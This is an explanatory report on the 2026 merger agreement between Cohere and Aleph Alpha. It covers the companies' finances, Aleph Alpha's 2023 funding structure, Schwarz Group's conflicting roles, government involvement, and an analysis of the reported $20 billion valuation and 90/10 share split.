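# The Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger agreement: terms, valuation and conditions

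## Cohere and Aleph Alpha before the deal

On 16 September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses and governments, and Aleph Alpha, a German company that sells AI software to similar customers, signed a definitive agreement to merge under the Cohere name. They announced the signing at the Canadian technology conference ALL IN (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI*). No public copy of the contract has surfaced, and Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that the companies did not disclose a price when they announced the plan in April. The $20 billion in headlines is a press figure for the combined company, and *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) still called it "reported" on the day of signing. Outsiders therefore have to piece the terms together from company statements,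 press reports that often rely on unnamed sources, and calculations from published numbers.

### How a share-for-share merger works

A definitive agreement is the signed contract that commits both sides to a merger. Ownership changes hands later, at closing. Closing conditions are events, such as a regulator's approval, that must happen first. The "combined company" here means Cohere after it has absorbed Aleph Alpha.

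Press accounts of the Cohere deal describe a share-for-share merger, with Aleph Alpha's shareholders receiving a minority of the combined company. In this kind of merger, the buyer issues new shares to the target's owners in exchange for their old ones. The target becomes part of the buyer, and its former owners become part-owners of the combined company rather than leaving with cash.

Private companies don't have a stock market price to start from, as listed companies do, so the two sides must agree what each is worth relative to the other, using revenue, growth, cash, contracts and the price outside investors last paid. Suppose a buyer has 800 shares and both sides agree that it is worth four times as much as the target. The buyer issues 200 new shares to the target's owners, who then hold 20% of the 1,000 total. The buyer's original owners still have their 800 shares, but their portion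 has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution.

The number of shares the target's owners receive depends only on the ratio between the two companies' valuations. The companies could value themselves at $800 million and $200 million, or at $8 billion and $2 billion, and the target's owners would receive the same 200 shares. A high headline value for a merged private company costs neither side anything, and it is weak evidence of worth until somebody pays cash at that value.

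Funding rounds supply that evidence. Investors and the company agree on a pre-money valuation, which is the company's worth before the new money arrives. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. An investor who puts in $100 million at a pre-money valuation of $900 million owns 10% of a company valued at $1 billion. The figure is most reliable when the investor buys plain shares. In structured financing, such as convertible debt or shares with special rights, the investor also gets protections and may accept a higher valuation in return.

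### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Toronto-based Cohere in 2019, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Gomez had been a researcher at Google Brain. The company sells to organisations and has never depended on a consumer chatbot. Its main models are called Command, and customers can run them on their own computers, as CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) explains. Other model families handle narrower jobs such as searching a company's data. Cohere also sells finished products for particular industries, including finance and telecommunications. North for Pharma, for example, is an agentic system (one that carries out tasks in several steps) for research and clinical development teams at drug companies.

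Both companies market their products as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can run under its own laws and control, without depending on a foreign supplier. Fortune (2026) describes a group of "middle powers", including Canada, Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, that want such systems as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. The appeal for a bank or ministry is more practical, because it can keep its data on machines it controls.

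The Canadian government put C$240 million into Cohere's Canadian data centre project and then, in 2025, signed a memorandum of understanding to use the company's tools across the public service, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*.

The revenue figure usually given for Cohere is $240 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is subscription income at its current rate, expressed as a yearly sum. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin, creating a $20 billion* gives that number beside the September 2025 valuation, while CFi.CN assigns it to 2026, so its date is unclear. A fast-growing company's ARR can be well above its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Cohere, being private, does not publish accounts that would show the difference.

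The valuation has a firmer basis, because investors paid cash. The research firm Sacra records a $500 million round in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion, up from $5.5 billion a year earlier, and a $100 million extension in September at $7 billion. The second valuation looks more like the first plus the new $100 million, rounded up, than a new assessment of the company's worth. By then Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). Its backers include the chip maker Nvidia and the investment firms Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures. The division of shares among founders, staff and investors is not public.

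### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha also dates from 2019, when Jonas Andrulis, who had worked at Apple, started it in Heidelberg with Samuel Weinbach. In April 2022 it released Luminous, a model that worked with images and with text in five languages. ChatGPT came out seven months later, and German politicians and newspapers began looking for a domestic rival. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement outside*, described a company of around 60 people whose founder was suddenly meeting the chancellor and appearing beside the economy minister.

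In the late summer of 2024, Aleph Alpha put PhariaAI at the centre of its business. The software helps companies and public bodies use AI models from Aleph Alpha or its competitors. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen, referring to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Mukherjee and Ersen later wrote that Aleph Alpha had abandoned the development of large models, but at the time of the change the company still meant to build language models. It no longer tried to outperform OpenAI or Meta, and the models were no longer its main commercial offer. In the state administration of Baden-Württemberg, an early user of PhariaAI, one part of the system ran on Aleph Alpha's model and another on a model from the French company Mistral.

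Andrulis counted 30 to 40 customers in 2024, with 90 to 95% of the business in Germany. By April 2026 they included the federal digital ministry, and a person familiar with the plans said these government contracts were a major draw for Cohere, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha shortly after the German startup ousted its*. Companies in Schwarz Group, the German retail group behind Lidl and Kaufland, were also customers and used the software to draft contracts and check legal texts.

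Bergen reported that Aleph Alpha had forecast €5.9 million of sales for 2023 and delivered just under €1 million. CFi.CN was still repeating the 2023 number on the day of the September signing. Much newer figures are available because organisations that lobby the German parliament file accounts in a public register. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) links to the company's accounts for 2025. The figures below come from those accounts, the *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, which cover the whole group.

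| € million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Staff costs | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Services bought from others | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Net loss | 2.1 | 34.1 |
| Cash at year end | 92.8 | 67.8 |

Aleph Alpha's revenue grew by 34% in 2025. The company had told investors to expect €20 million for 2024 and €70 million for 2025, according to documents seen by Bloomberg News, so it comfortably beat the first target and missed the second by a wide margin. Costs grew much faster than sales. The workforce grew from about 200 in September 2024 to 350 by early 2026, when the company planned to cut 50 jobs, according to the EU agency Eurofound's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). The company was losing 82 cents for every euro of revenue, but it was not about to run out of money, since its cash fell by €25 million in 2025 and it had more than twice that left.

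### What the November 2023 funding was worth

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha (2023) announced a Series B of more than $500 million. Besides share purchases, the company included in that total an investment in applied research by IPAI, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn, along with commitments to joint business development and licences that investors bought in advance. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarz, Bosch Invest in AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023) gives the total as €466 million, a figure from the newspaper Handelsblatt. Bergen later published the breakdown of the total, which the company had confirmed only well after the round.

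| Part of the round | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | €110 million | Money for shares in Aleph Alpha |
| Research grant | €300 million | Ten-year funding from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation |
| Revenue guarantees | about €56 million (calculated as the remainder) | Promises of future business from investors |

So less than a quarter of the headline sum was investment in the ordinary sense. Osborne Clarke, the law firm that advised Aleph Alpha, converts the $500 million to €486 million, which would put the guarantees at about €76 million.

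Aleph Alpha explained in *Lighthouse for sovereign AI development in Germany* (2024) that the €300 million research grant was for Aleph Alpha Research, a separate company that belongs to the non-profit IPAI Foundation. Aleph Alpha held an exclusive licence to sell products based on the results. Under that arrangement, a buyer of Aleph Alpha gets the licence, while the research company stays with the foundation. According to Osborne Clarke, Aleph Alpha was also to transfer significant parts of its language model to the non-profit side for non-commercial research.

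The filed accounts support the €110 million figure. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha*, a funding database entry, lists rounds of €5.3 million and €23 million in 2021, which together with the €110 million make €138.3 million. At the end of 2024, Aleph Alpha's capital reserve, the amount shareholders have paid in above the face value of their shares, was €138.5 million. The match may be partly coincidence, because Tech.eu gives no amounts for two smaller investments by SAP and Deutsche Bank. Still, the company never received anything close to €466 million in equity. Tech.eu's total of €494 million raised counts the grant and the guarantees as if they were share capital.

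Some outlets also give a valuation for the round, and The Next Web says Aleph Alpha was worth around €2.7 billion after it. Bergen reported in 2024 that the company had never disclosed a valuation, and the chair of its board, Andre Retterath, said the unusual structure made one difficult to calculate. No company statement or filing supports the €2.7 billion, and the ownership figures make it hard to believe. At that valuation, €110 million would have bought about 4% of the company. Yet Schwarz Group and Bosch Ventures, which both became shareholders in the 2023 round, together held just under 20% in January 2026. If they paid €110 million or less for those shares, the whole company was worth at most about €550 million. That ceiling would be too low if they also bought shares from earlier investors or received some as part of the wider package.

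The 2025 accounts allow a second estimate. During the year Aleph Alpha issued new shares with a face value of €405, and its capital reserve rose by €4.25 million. If the whole increase came from the sale of these shares, buyers paid about €10,500 per euro of face value. At that price, the company's full share capital of €57,977 would be worth roughly €609 million. Aleph Alpha did not disclose in the filing who received the shares, and if they were sold at a discount, to staff for example, this estimate is too low. Both estimates rely on limited data and neither is an agreed valuation, but they are close to each other and less than a quarter of €2.7 billion.

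### Aleph Alpha's owners and the departure of its founder

In January 2026 Andrulis was Aleph Alpha's largest shareholder with 28%, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. The same article, citing the business magazine Wirtschaftswoche, puts Schwarz Group's stake at just under 14% and Bosch Ventures' at around 6%. Both reportedly had special rights to veto certain decisions. Other holders, whose individual stakes are not public, owned the remaining half or so. Investors over the years included the venture capital firms Earlybird, Lakestar and 468 Capital, and later SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Burda.

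On 28 January 2026 Schwarz Group (2026) announced that it intended to buy Bosch Ventures' shares, subject to regulatory approval. It named no price. The two stakes add up to about 20%. The Decoder wrote in April that Schwarz Group owned more than 20%, which would fit a completed purchase, though neither side appears to have confirmed completion.

Schwarz Group's influence went beyond its votes. Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online business, became co-chief executive alongside Andrulis in the summer of 2025. Andrulis gave up the post that October. Aleph Alpha presented the change as the next step in a reorganisation begun in July, and said that Andrulis would chair the board and Ilhan Scheer, formerly of the consultancy Accenture, would join Spörri as co-chief executive on 1 January 2026. The chief operating officer, Carsten Dirks, left at the same time, by mutual agreement according to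 heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. Andrulis never became chair. Neue Zürcher Zeitung reported that he had been forced out. He told the paper "I'm out" but would not discuss Schwarz Group's role.

When Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan in April, Aleph Alpha's founder still had the largest known stake in the company but no longer held a position there. Schwarz Group was both an owner and a customer of Aleph Alpha, and a former Schwarz manager helped run the company. Schwarz was also about to help finance the buyer, Cohere. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) announced €500 million in structured financing.

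## The April 2026 plan and Schwarz Group's part in it

The talks became public late on 9 April 2026, when the German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Cohere and Aleph Alpha were negotiating a merger with the German government's support. It cited unnamed government and industry sources, according to Reuters' *Canada's Cohere, Germany's Aleph Alpha in merger talks, Handelsblatt reports* (2026). Heise's *A political marriage* summarises Handelsblatt's report as saying that the negotiations had been under way since the start of the year and were at an advanced stage.

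Neither company confirmed this. Aleph Alpha told Reuters that partnership talks were standard practice in the AI industry and that it had its own independent strategy. Cohere said it met companies and institutions across Germany and Europe and kept evaluating its opportunities, according to a copy of the Reuters report posted on Infinity Compliance. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Handelsblatt that it would send "a very strong signal" if leading AI companies from Germany and Canada joined forces.

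### What the companies announced on 24 April

Two weeks later the companies presented their plan at a press conference in Berlin. Wildberger and his Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, appeared with Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez; Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach; and Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, Schwarz Group's technology division.

Gomez gave several reasons for the deal, according to heise's *AI Collaboration*. He said Aleph Alpha had long experience with small language models, which need less computing power, and knew European languages better than Cohere did. It also had access to European public authorities. Solomon said Canada wanted "access to markets where our values are shared."

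In their joint press release, as published by Schwarz Digits, the companies announced "their plan to join forces" and described a "planned combined entity, subject to approval by shareholders as well as competent authorities". They did not claim in the release to have signed a definitive agreement or completed a purchase.

Many headlines went further and described an acquisition. Constellation Research published *Cohere acquires Aleph Alpha to form US AI counterweight*, The Decoder also had Cohere taking over its German rival, and Mukherjee and Ersen wrote that Cohere had "agreed on Friday to buy" the company. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) called the news a strategic partnership, which is too weak for a plan to become one company. The most accurate description was "planned merger", in MLex's *Cohere-Aleph Alpha merger ‘strong signal for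 Germany as an AI hub’* (2026).

The difference matters because the two sides signed their definitive agreement only on 16 September. Companies that announce a deal before signing one often have a letter of intent, which usually binds them to secrecy and a period of exclusive negotiation, but not to the deal itself. Whether Cohere and Aleph Alpha had such a letter in April is not public. If they did, either side could probably still have withdrawn during the summer.

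### Merger or acquisition

Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen in the same sentence that Cohere was "bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere" and that "we are going to merge the two entities." Gomez called the deal a merger when he spoke to journalists in Berlin. A person familiar with the deal told BetaKit, on condition of anonymity, that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha.

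The anonymous account fits the other evidence. The combined company keeps Cohere's name and chief executive, and Cohere's shareholders reportedly receive about 90% of the shares. The Logic also described Cohere as the larger company before the deal. The plan is therefore best described as Cohere acquiring Aleph Alpha and paying with its own shares. "Merger" is a fair word for the method, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that the two sides would have equal power.

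Calling a purchase a merger makes little difference under competition law and does not avoid a review, because the authorities look at what a transaction does to the market. For example, when the German government answered questions in the Bundestag, the German parliament, about an unrelated takeover, it used both the ordinary word for a takeover and the legal term *Zusammenschluss* (a combination of companies) for the deal. The legal test was whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition.

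The deal's legal form, whatever the companies call it, affects what happens to Aleph Alpha's contracts. These include its agreements with the federal digital ministry and its exclusive research licence. In a share purchase, the target survives as a subsidiary and keeps its contracts, although some contracts let the other party leave when the owner changes. In a full legal merger, one company dissolves and its contracts pass to the other. German law allows such mergers across borders only with companies from the European Economic Area, so Cohere, which is based in Toronto, would normally buy the shares or go through a European subsidiary. The companies did not say in April which form they would use.

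The choice of words mattered more politically. German politicians had treated Aleph Alpha as the country's answer to OpenAI, and a merger sounds better than a sale to a foreign buyer. Wildberger joked in Berlin that the company had "German-Canadian citizenship", but heise concluded that the Canadians would clearly be in charge.

In Canada, it was reassuring to describe the deal as an acquisition by Cohere. BetaKit's source also said that Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual property in Canada. Solomon stressed in a statement that the company was "Canadian-founded, Canadian-headquartered". Gomez had told an audience in Toronto in June 2025 that Cohere was not for sale and that he thought "acquisition is failure". He was talking about an exit that would take Cohere out of Canada, so his remark does not conflict with Cohere now being the buyer.

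Calling the deal a merger or a sale does not answer the main questions of German customers and staff, such as who could get access to their data and how much research would stay in Heidelberg. Gomez promised that Aleph Alpha's workforce would grow. The companies also promised to respect European wishes on sovereignty, but heise noted that no standardised rules for this existed yet. The EU was planning a Cloud and AI Development Act, which could set criteria for suppliers to European public administrations. A Canadian-controlled supplier would have to meet any such criteria whether its German arm had merged or been sold.

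### Schwarz Group's €500 million

Alongside the plan, Schwarz Group promised money for Cohere's Series E funding round. In a heading of their joint release, the companies wrote that Schwarz would "commit" €500 million, or about $600 million. Below it, they wrote that the Schwarz companies "intend to back" the round as lead investor with a "structured financing commitment" of that size. A lead investor normally negotiates the main terms of a round, and other investors then join on similar terms.

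Mukherjee and Ersen shortened this to say that Schwarz would invest $600 million. Chadwick told them Cohere hoped to close the round "in the next few months" but gave no further details. The first part closed on 29 October, led by Schwarz companies, according to Schwarz Digits' stated plan and Sacra's later funding record.

Structured financing, unlike a plain share purchase, can take many forms, and the companies have not disclosed:

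- whether Schwarz is providing a loan that can turn into shares, shares with special rights, or a mixture
- the valuation at which the money buys or turns into shares
- whether Cohere receives it all at once or in instalments tied to targets
- whether Schwarz gets a board seat, vetoes or priority over other shareholders if somebody buys Cohere
- whether the money depends on the merger closing, or on Cohere spending some of it on Schwarz's cloud service

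These terms can greatly change the value of an investment. Suppose an investor pays $600 million for 6% of a company valued at $10 billion, and the company later sells for $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor receives 6% of the price, or $120 million. If the investor has the right to take its original money out first, it receives $600 million and the other shareholders divide the remaining $1.4 billion. Unless they know the terms, outsiders can infer little from the €500 million about what Schwarz thinks Cohere is worth.

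Whether the investment depends on the merger also matters. BetaKit described the promised money as going into the combined company, while the joint release refers to the Series E "of Cohere". If Schwarz could withhold the money until the merger closed, it would have strong leverage over Cohere during the negotiations. If the investment didn't depend on the merger, Cohere could take the money even if a regulator blocked the deal.

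Aleph Alpha's 2023 round, in which Schwarz also took part, is a good reason not to count the €500 million as share capital before the terms are known.

### Owner, investor, supplier and customer

Schwarz's contribution included its cloud service STACKIT as well as money. STACKIT rents out computing power from data centres, as Amazon and Microsoft do. In the joint release, the companies said they planned to "deploy a sovereign offering" on STACKIT, and the heads of Schwarz Digits called it the "technical backbone" of the whole project. The second phrase suggests that most of the European business would run on STACKIT, whereas a single product there would leave Cohere free to use other clouds for everything else. No contract with prices, volumes or an exclusivity clause is public.

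Schumann said Schwarz would contribute computing capacity and cloud services, and help with research. heise judged that the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz Digits. It also pointed out that the group had its own reasons for taking part, since its cloud business benefits when European companies depend less on American and Chinese providers.

Schwarz therefore has four different connections to the deal:

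| Schwarz's role | What it would want |
|---|---|
| Owner of about 20% of Aleph Alpha | A large share of the combined company for Aleph Alpha's owners |
| New investor in Cohere | A low price for its shares or strong protections, and a rising value afterwards |
| Cloud supplier | Large, long contracts at good prices for STACKIT |
| Customer for AI software | Low prices and products that suit its retail business |

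During negotiations, a lower valuation of Cohere would have helped Schwarz in two ways, because Aleph Alpha's owners would have received more of the combined company and Schwarz's new money would have bought more shares. Cohere's existing investors had good reason to resist a lower valuation.

Schwarz's interests may have differed from those of Aleph Alpha's other shareholders. If Schwarz owns 20% of Aleph Alpha, every €10 million off the company's price costs Schwarz €2 million and the other owners €8 million. A cloud contract or financing terms worth an extra €10 million would benefit Schwarz alone. Schwarz could therefore gain by accepting less for Aleph Alpha in exchange for better contract or financing terms. There is no evidence that it did so, but the other owners had reason to check. Schwarz had a seat on Aleph Alpha's supervisory board, according to heise, while the founder, Jonas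 Andrulis, who was one of the other owners, by then had no post that would have let him check.

A similar problem would continue after closing. If Schwarz held 5% of the combined company and the company overpaid STACKIT by €1 million, Schwarz would lose €50,000 as a shareholder and gain €1 million as a supplier. But Schwarz would also lose a lot if Cohere failed, so it may offer better terms than a cloud provider with no stake in the company.

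Companies have well-known ways to manage such conflicts. Directors connected to the interested shareholder can stay out of the vote, an outside firm can value the two companies, and independent directors can approve supply contracts. Neither the April release nor the press accounts mention any of these. Shareholders had to approve the deal, but no one has disclosed whether Schwarz could vote its own Aleph Alpha shares. Cohere is private, so it isn't subject to the stock-exchange rules that make listed companies disclose large transactions with major shareholders.

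In its September release on the signing, Cohere (2026) advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty." As described, these safeguards concern control over technology and data. They may also limit Schwarz's influence, but nothing in that wording indicates rules on its financing or cloud contracts.

### What the German and Canadian governments promised

The two governments had been building closer ties in AI for months. They announced a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance on 8 December 2025. On 14 February 2026, Solomon and Wildberger signed a joint declaration of intent on AI alongside the Munich Security Conference and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a platform for cooperation with trusted partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The governments wanted to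 expand secure computing infrastructure, bring research to market faster and train more specialists.

The Canadian announcement doesn't mention Cohere or Aleph Alpha, and it contains no promise to buy anything. The only AI developer it names is LawZero, a Canadian non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also names Germany as Country of the Year at the ALL IN conference in September, where Cohere and Aleph Alpha later presented their signed agreement.

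Wildberger was meanwhile talking to the companies directly. Rebecca Lenhard, a Green member of the German parliament, asked the government in a written question which talks he had held with Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Schwarz Group about the merger, and what commitments had resulted. Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, replied on 4 May with a list that included talks on 15 January, 6 March and 31 March (Bundestag, *Schriftliche Fragen*, 2026). The minister's contacts therefore began before the February declaration and continued until shortly before Handelsblatt's first report.

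Handelsblatt had also reported that the German government pressed for some development work to take place in Germany and wanted the combined company to use data centres under European law that countries outside the EU could not access. Schwarz Digits, which already owned part of Aleph Alpha, offers such data centres, so the government's demands favoured it.

Reports that Germany would become an anchor customer (a large early buyer whose orders give a supplier steady income) come from the same Handelsblatt article. Reuters wrote that the government "would be willing to" become a key customer, while heise wrote that it "intends to" become one. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and even heise's stronger wording states only an intention, with no amount, product or date.

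Jarzombek's answer gives little support to the idea of a firm promise. He declined to describe the contents of the talks, citing confidentiality, but wrote that the government had no documentation of any resulting commitments, letters of intent or orders to examine proposals. The answer covers only the digital minister's talks up to early May, and it does not rule out a spoken assurance. But a purchase contract would have been documented, so the answer is strong evidence that those talks had not led to one by then.

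On 21 May, the federal government awarded contracts worth about €250 million for a sovereign AI cloud for public administration, Chizhik (2026) reported in *Germany Stack*. One winning consortium consisted of Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems and the software company SAP, and the other of SVA, Codesphere and Schwarz Digits. Schwarz thus became a federal AI supplier without waiting for the merger. Neither consortium included Cohere or Aleph Alpha, but the contracts are for a platform on which authorities can run AI applications, so the government could still buy Cohere's models to use on it.

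The award also shows why it is hard to promise the merged company an anchor customer. Public bodies in the EU generally have to put large contracts out to tender, so a minister who encourages a merger can't simply assign the resulting company a large order. Losing bidders can also object. Google and the German IT company adesso had filed complaints about the cloud tender, and the award could go ahead only after they withdrew them, according to Deutsche Telekom.

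No purchase contract between the German government and the combined company is public. Aleph Alpha's work for the digital ministry predates the plan, so it is not evidence of a new commitment. Canada's support was more concrete, since the Canadian government had already funded Cohere's data centre project and signed a memorandum to use Cohere's tools. Solomon said in Berlin, "We take care of our champions," and gave government contracts as an example.

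### The negotiations from April to September

The two sides signed nearly five months after the Berlin press conference. They did not say publicly what they were negotiating in that time or why it took so long. The open points probably included those missing from the April release, such as the exchange of shares, the powers of the German side and the terms of Schwarz's financing.

In late August the specialist news service Tagesspiegel Background reported, with comments from Gomez, that the companies would soon finalise the merger. The website FinanzNachrichten carried the news under the headline *Bericht* (2026), describing the merger as "kurz vor Abschluss", which can mean close to signing or close to completion. Later events fit the first meaning, as the companies signed about three weeks later. Soltys reported on 16 September that Cohere had reached terms with Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's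 shareholders still owned their company that day because the closing conditions had not yet been met.

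## The reported $20 billion value and the 90/10 share split

The companies have not published a price for Aleph Alpha or said how many Cohere shares its owners will receive. The press has instead reported a value of about $20 billion for the combined company and a 90/10 split of its shares. Both figures appeared on 24 April 2026, the day of the Berlin press conference.

### Where the two numbers came from

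The $20 billion figure appears in the opening sentence of the Financial Times' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree $20bn transatlantic AI tie-up*. The paper gave no source for it, and both companies declined to comment on the financial details. The Next Web credited the same figure to Handelsblatt and called it an estimate, while ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* credited the Financial Times. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026) gave the number "as has been reported" without naming a source. It is unclear whether the Financial Times and Handelsblatt had separate sources.

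The 90/10 split comes from the German newspaper Handelsblatt. Mukherjee, Pasquini and colleagues credited the newspaper in *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*, but left out the $20 billion value. Other writers soon dropped the attribution. Three days later, Patience (2026) stated the split as fact in *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*, an analyst's note for the research firm Futurum.

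The Financial Times reported different share terms. Two people familiar with them said Aleph Alpha's shareholders would receive one Cohere share for every nine they held. Taken literally, this gives a 90/10 split only if the two companies have the same number of shares, which is very unlikely. Aleph Alpha is a GmbH, a German private company whose shares must each have a face value of at least one euro. Its share capital was €57,977 at the end of 2025, so it had at most that many shares, and its owners would receive at most about 6,400 Cohere shares. Even that many would make up a tenth of the combined company only if Cohere's existing owners held about 58,000 shares, each worth some $120,000 at Cohere's 2025 valuation, but start-ups that pay staff partly in shares usually have millions of them.

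The two people more likely meant that Aleph Alpha's owners would get one share in the combined company for every nine held by Cohere's owners, which is a 90/10 split. If so, the Financial Times supports Handelsblatt's number, although both papers may have relied on the same people.

Reports on the September signing did not confirm either figure. BetaKit attributed the $20 billion value to an April Financial Times report, and CFi.CN also dated it to April. Neither mentioned the split. Deutscher gave no new source for the $20 billion. Both figures were nearly five months old when the companies signed, and later negotiations could have changed either.

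### What Aleph Alpha's owners would receive

Headlines about a "$20B deal" make it easy to think that Cohere is paying $20 billion for Aleph Alpha. The figure is the value of both companies together, and Cohere's shareholders already own by far the larger one. The price of Aleph Alpha is the part of the combined company that goes to its owners:

- 10% of $20 billion is $2 billion for Aleph Alpha's owners.
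- 90% of $20 billion is $18 billion for Cohere's owners.

Aleph Alpha's owners would receive their 10%, or $2 billion, in Cohere shares, so they would get less if Cohere were worth less than $18 billion. That figure is about 2.6 times the $7 billion at which investors valued Cohere in September 2025, seven months before the April reports.

| Value of Cohere alone | Value of the combined company | Aleph Alpha's 10% |
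|---|---|---|
| $7 billion (September 2025 valuation) | $7.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $18 billion (implied by the April reports) | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The first row assumes that the split is fair, meaning that Aleph Alpha is worth one-ninth as much as Cohere. At the last known price investors had paid when the plan was announced, Cohere was offering shares worth about $780 million, or roughly €650 million. This conversion and those below use $1.20 to the euro, the approximate rate in the companies' April release.

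The comparison with Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding depends on which valuation is used. The Financial Times wrote that the round valued the company at roughly €500 million, far below The Next Web's €2.7 billion. The FT gave no source either, and it may have confused the valuation with the round's headline total of more than $500 million. But its figure is close to the €550 million to €610 million that Aleph Alpha's ownership figures and accounts suggest.

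A price of $2 billion (about €1.7 billion) means either that Aleph Alpha's value more than tripled from €500 million in two and a half years, or that its owners would be accepting a loss of more than a third from €2.7 billion. The increase is much more likely, because little evidence supports the €2.7 billion figure.

The older valuations also imply a split close to the reported one. If Aleph Alpha was worth €500 million ($600 million) and Cohere $7 billion, Aleph Alpha made up about 8% of the total. Using the €609 million estimated from its 2025 share issue raises this to 9.5%. The reported 10% is slightly higher than both. At €2.7 billion, Aleph Alpha would have made up almost a third of the total, and its owners would have had good reason to reject 10%. This comparison holds even if the $20 billion is wrong, because it depends only on the ratio between the two companies' values.

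It is also unclear whether the $20 billion included money that Cohere had yet to raise, and the Financial Times did not specify. BetaKit cited a September report in The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that Cohere was close to raising $2 billion to $3 billion in its Series E. If the April figure included $3 billion of new money, the two existing businesses were together worth $17 billion and Aleph Alpha's 10% was worth $1.7 billion.

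### The multiple of revenue

Investors often compare young companies by dividing their value by their revenue. The $20 billion value is about 83 times Cohere's $240 million of ARR.

Dividing the $20 billion by Cohere's $240 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) overstates the multiple a little, because only the $20 billion includes Aleph Alpha. Adding Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue of €41.5 million, or about $50 million, lowers the multiple from 83 to 69. Cohere's $18 billion share is 75 times its ARR, and Aleph Alpha's $2 billion share is 40 times its revenue.

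The sources also disagree about what the $240 million measures. Deutscher, citing CNBC, calls it Cohere's 2025 revenue, while Patience calls it ARR and says it was up from $62 million at the end of 2024. If Patience is right and Cohere reached $240 million only towards the end of 2025, its revenue for the year was much lower, roughly $130 million to $150 million assuming steady growth. The $20 billion value would then be more than 130 times Cohere's 2025 revenue.

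A buyer at 83 times revenue is counting on very fast growth. Suppose, for illustration, that in five years Cohere has matured and investors value it at 10 times revenue. To be worth $20 billion, it would need $2 billion in revenue, which means growing 53% a year from $240 million. Investors who bought at $20 billion would then have earned nothing. For them to earn 20% a year, Cohere would have to be worth about $50 billion, which would require $5 billion in revenue and growth of about 83% a year. If Cohere issued more shares, it would have to grow even faster, because each investor would own a smaller part of it.

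Cohere had recently grown faster than that. Its ARR almost quadrupled in 2025, on Patience's figures. Another year at the same rate would take it to about $930 million, and $20 billion would then be only 22 times ARR. But growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and few companies quadruple their sales twice in a row. At Aleph Alpha's 2025 growth rate of 34%, a company would need more than seven years to grow from $240 million to $2 billion.

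### Does the split follow the companies' revenues?

The 90/10 split may reflect the two companies' relative revenues. osna.fm's *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants* cites unnamed reports that the split is "intended to align" with those revenues. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, from the newsletter hightechinvesting, says only that the split probably corresponds roughly to the revenue ratio. Neither gives the revenue figures.

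The published figures mostly don't fit it:

| Aleph Alpha | Cohere | Aleph Alpha's part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| €41.5 million revenue, 2025 | $240 million ARR, 2025 | 17% |
| €41.5 million revenue, 2025 | $130–150 million revenue, 2025 (estimate from above) | 25–28% |
| €31.0 million revenue, 2024 | $240 million ARR, 2025 | 13% |
| About €20 million ARR, September 2024 | $240 million ARR, 2025 | 9% |

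The first row uses the best published figures, which would give Aleph Alpha's owners 17% of the combined company. Comparing a full year's revenue with ARR favours Cohere, because Cohere was growing quickly. The second row corrects for this with a rough estimate, which moves the result further from the reported 90/10 split.

Only the last row comes close to 10%. It uses an ARR of roughly €20 million, a figure that two people familiar with Aleph Alpha's finances gave Bergen in 2024. Whoever first made the revenue argument may have compared that old figure with Cohere's new one. A fair comparison for late 2024 would use Cohere's ARR at the time, $62 million, which would put Aleph Alpha at about 28%.

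The 90/10 split could still reflect the companies' revenue forecasts. Companies negotiating a merger usually consider expected as well as past revenue, and Cohere was growing much faster than Aleph Alpha. If Aleph Alpha's revenue stayed at $50 million, Cohere would need about $450 million for a 90/10 ratio, which it would have reached by the middle of 2026 at its 2025 growth rate. The companies' forecasts are not public, and the split does not match the revenue they had reported.

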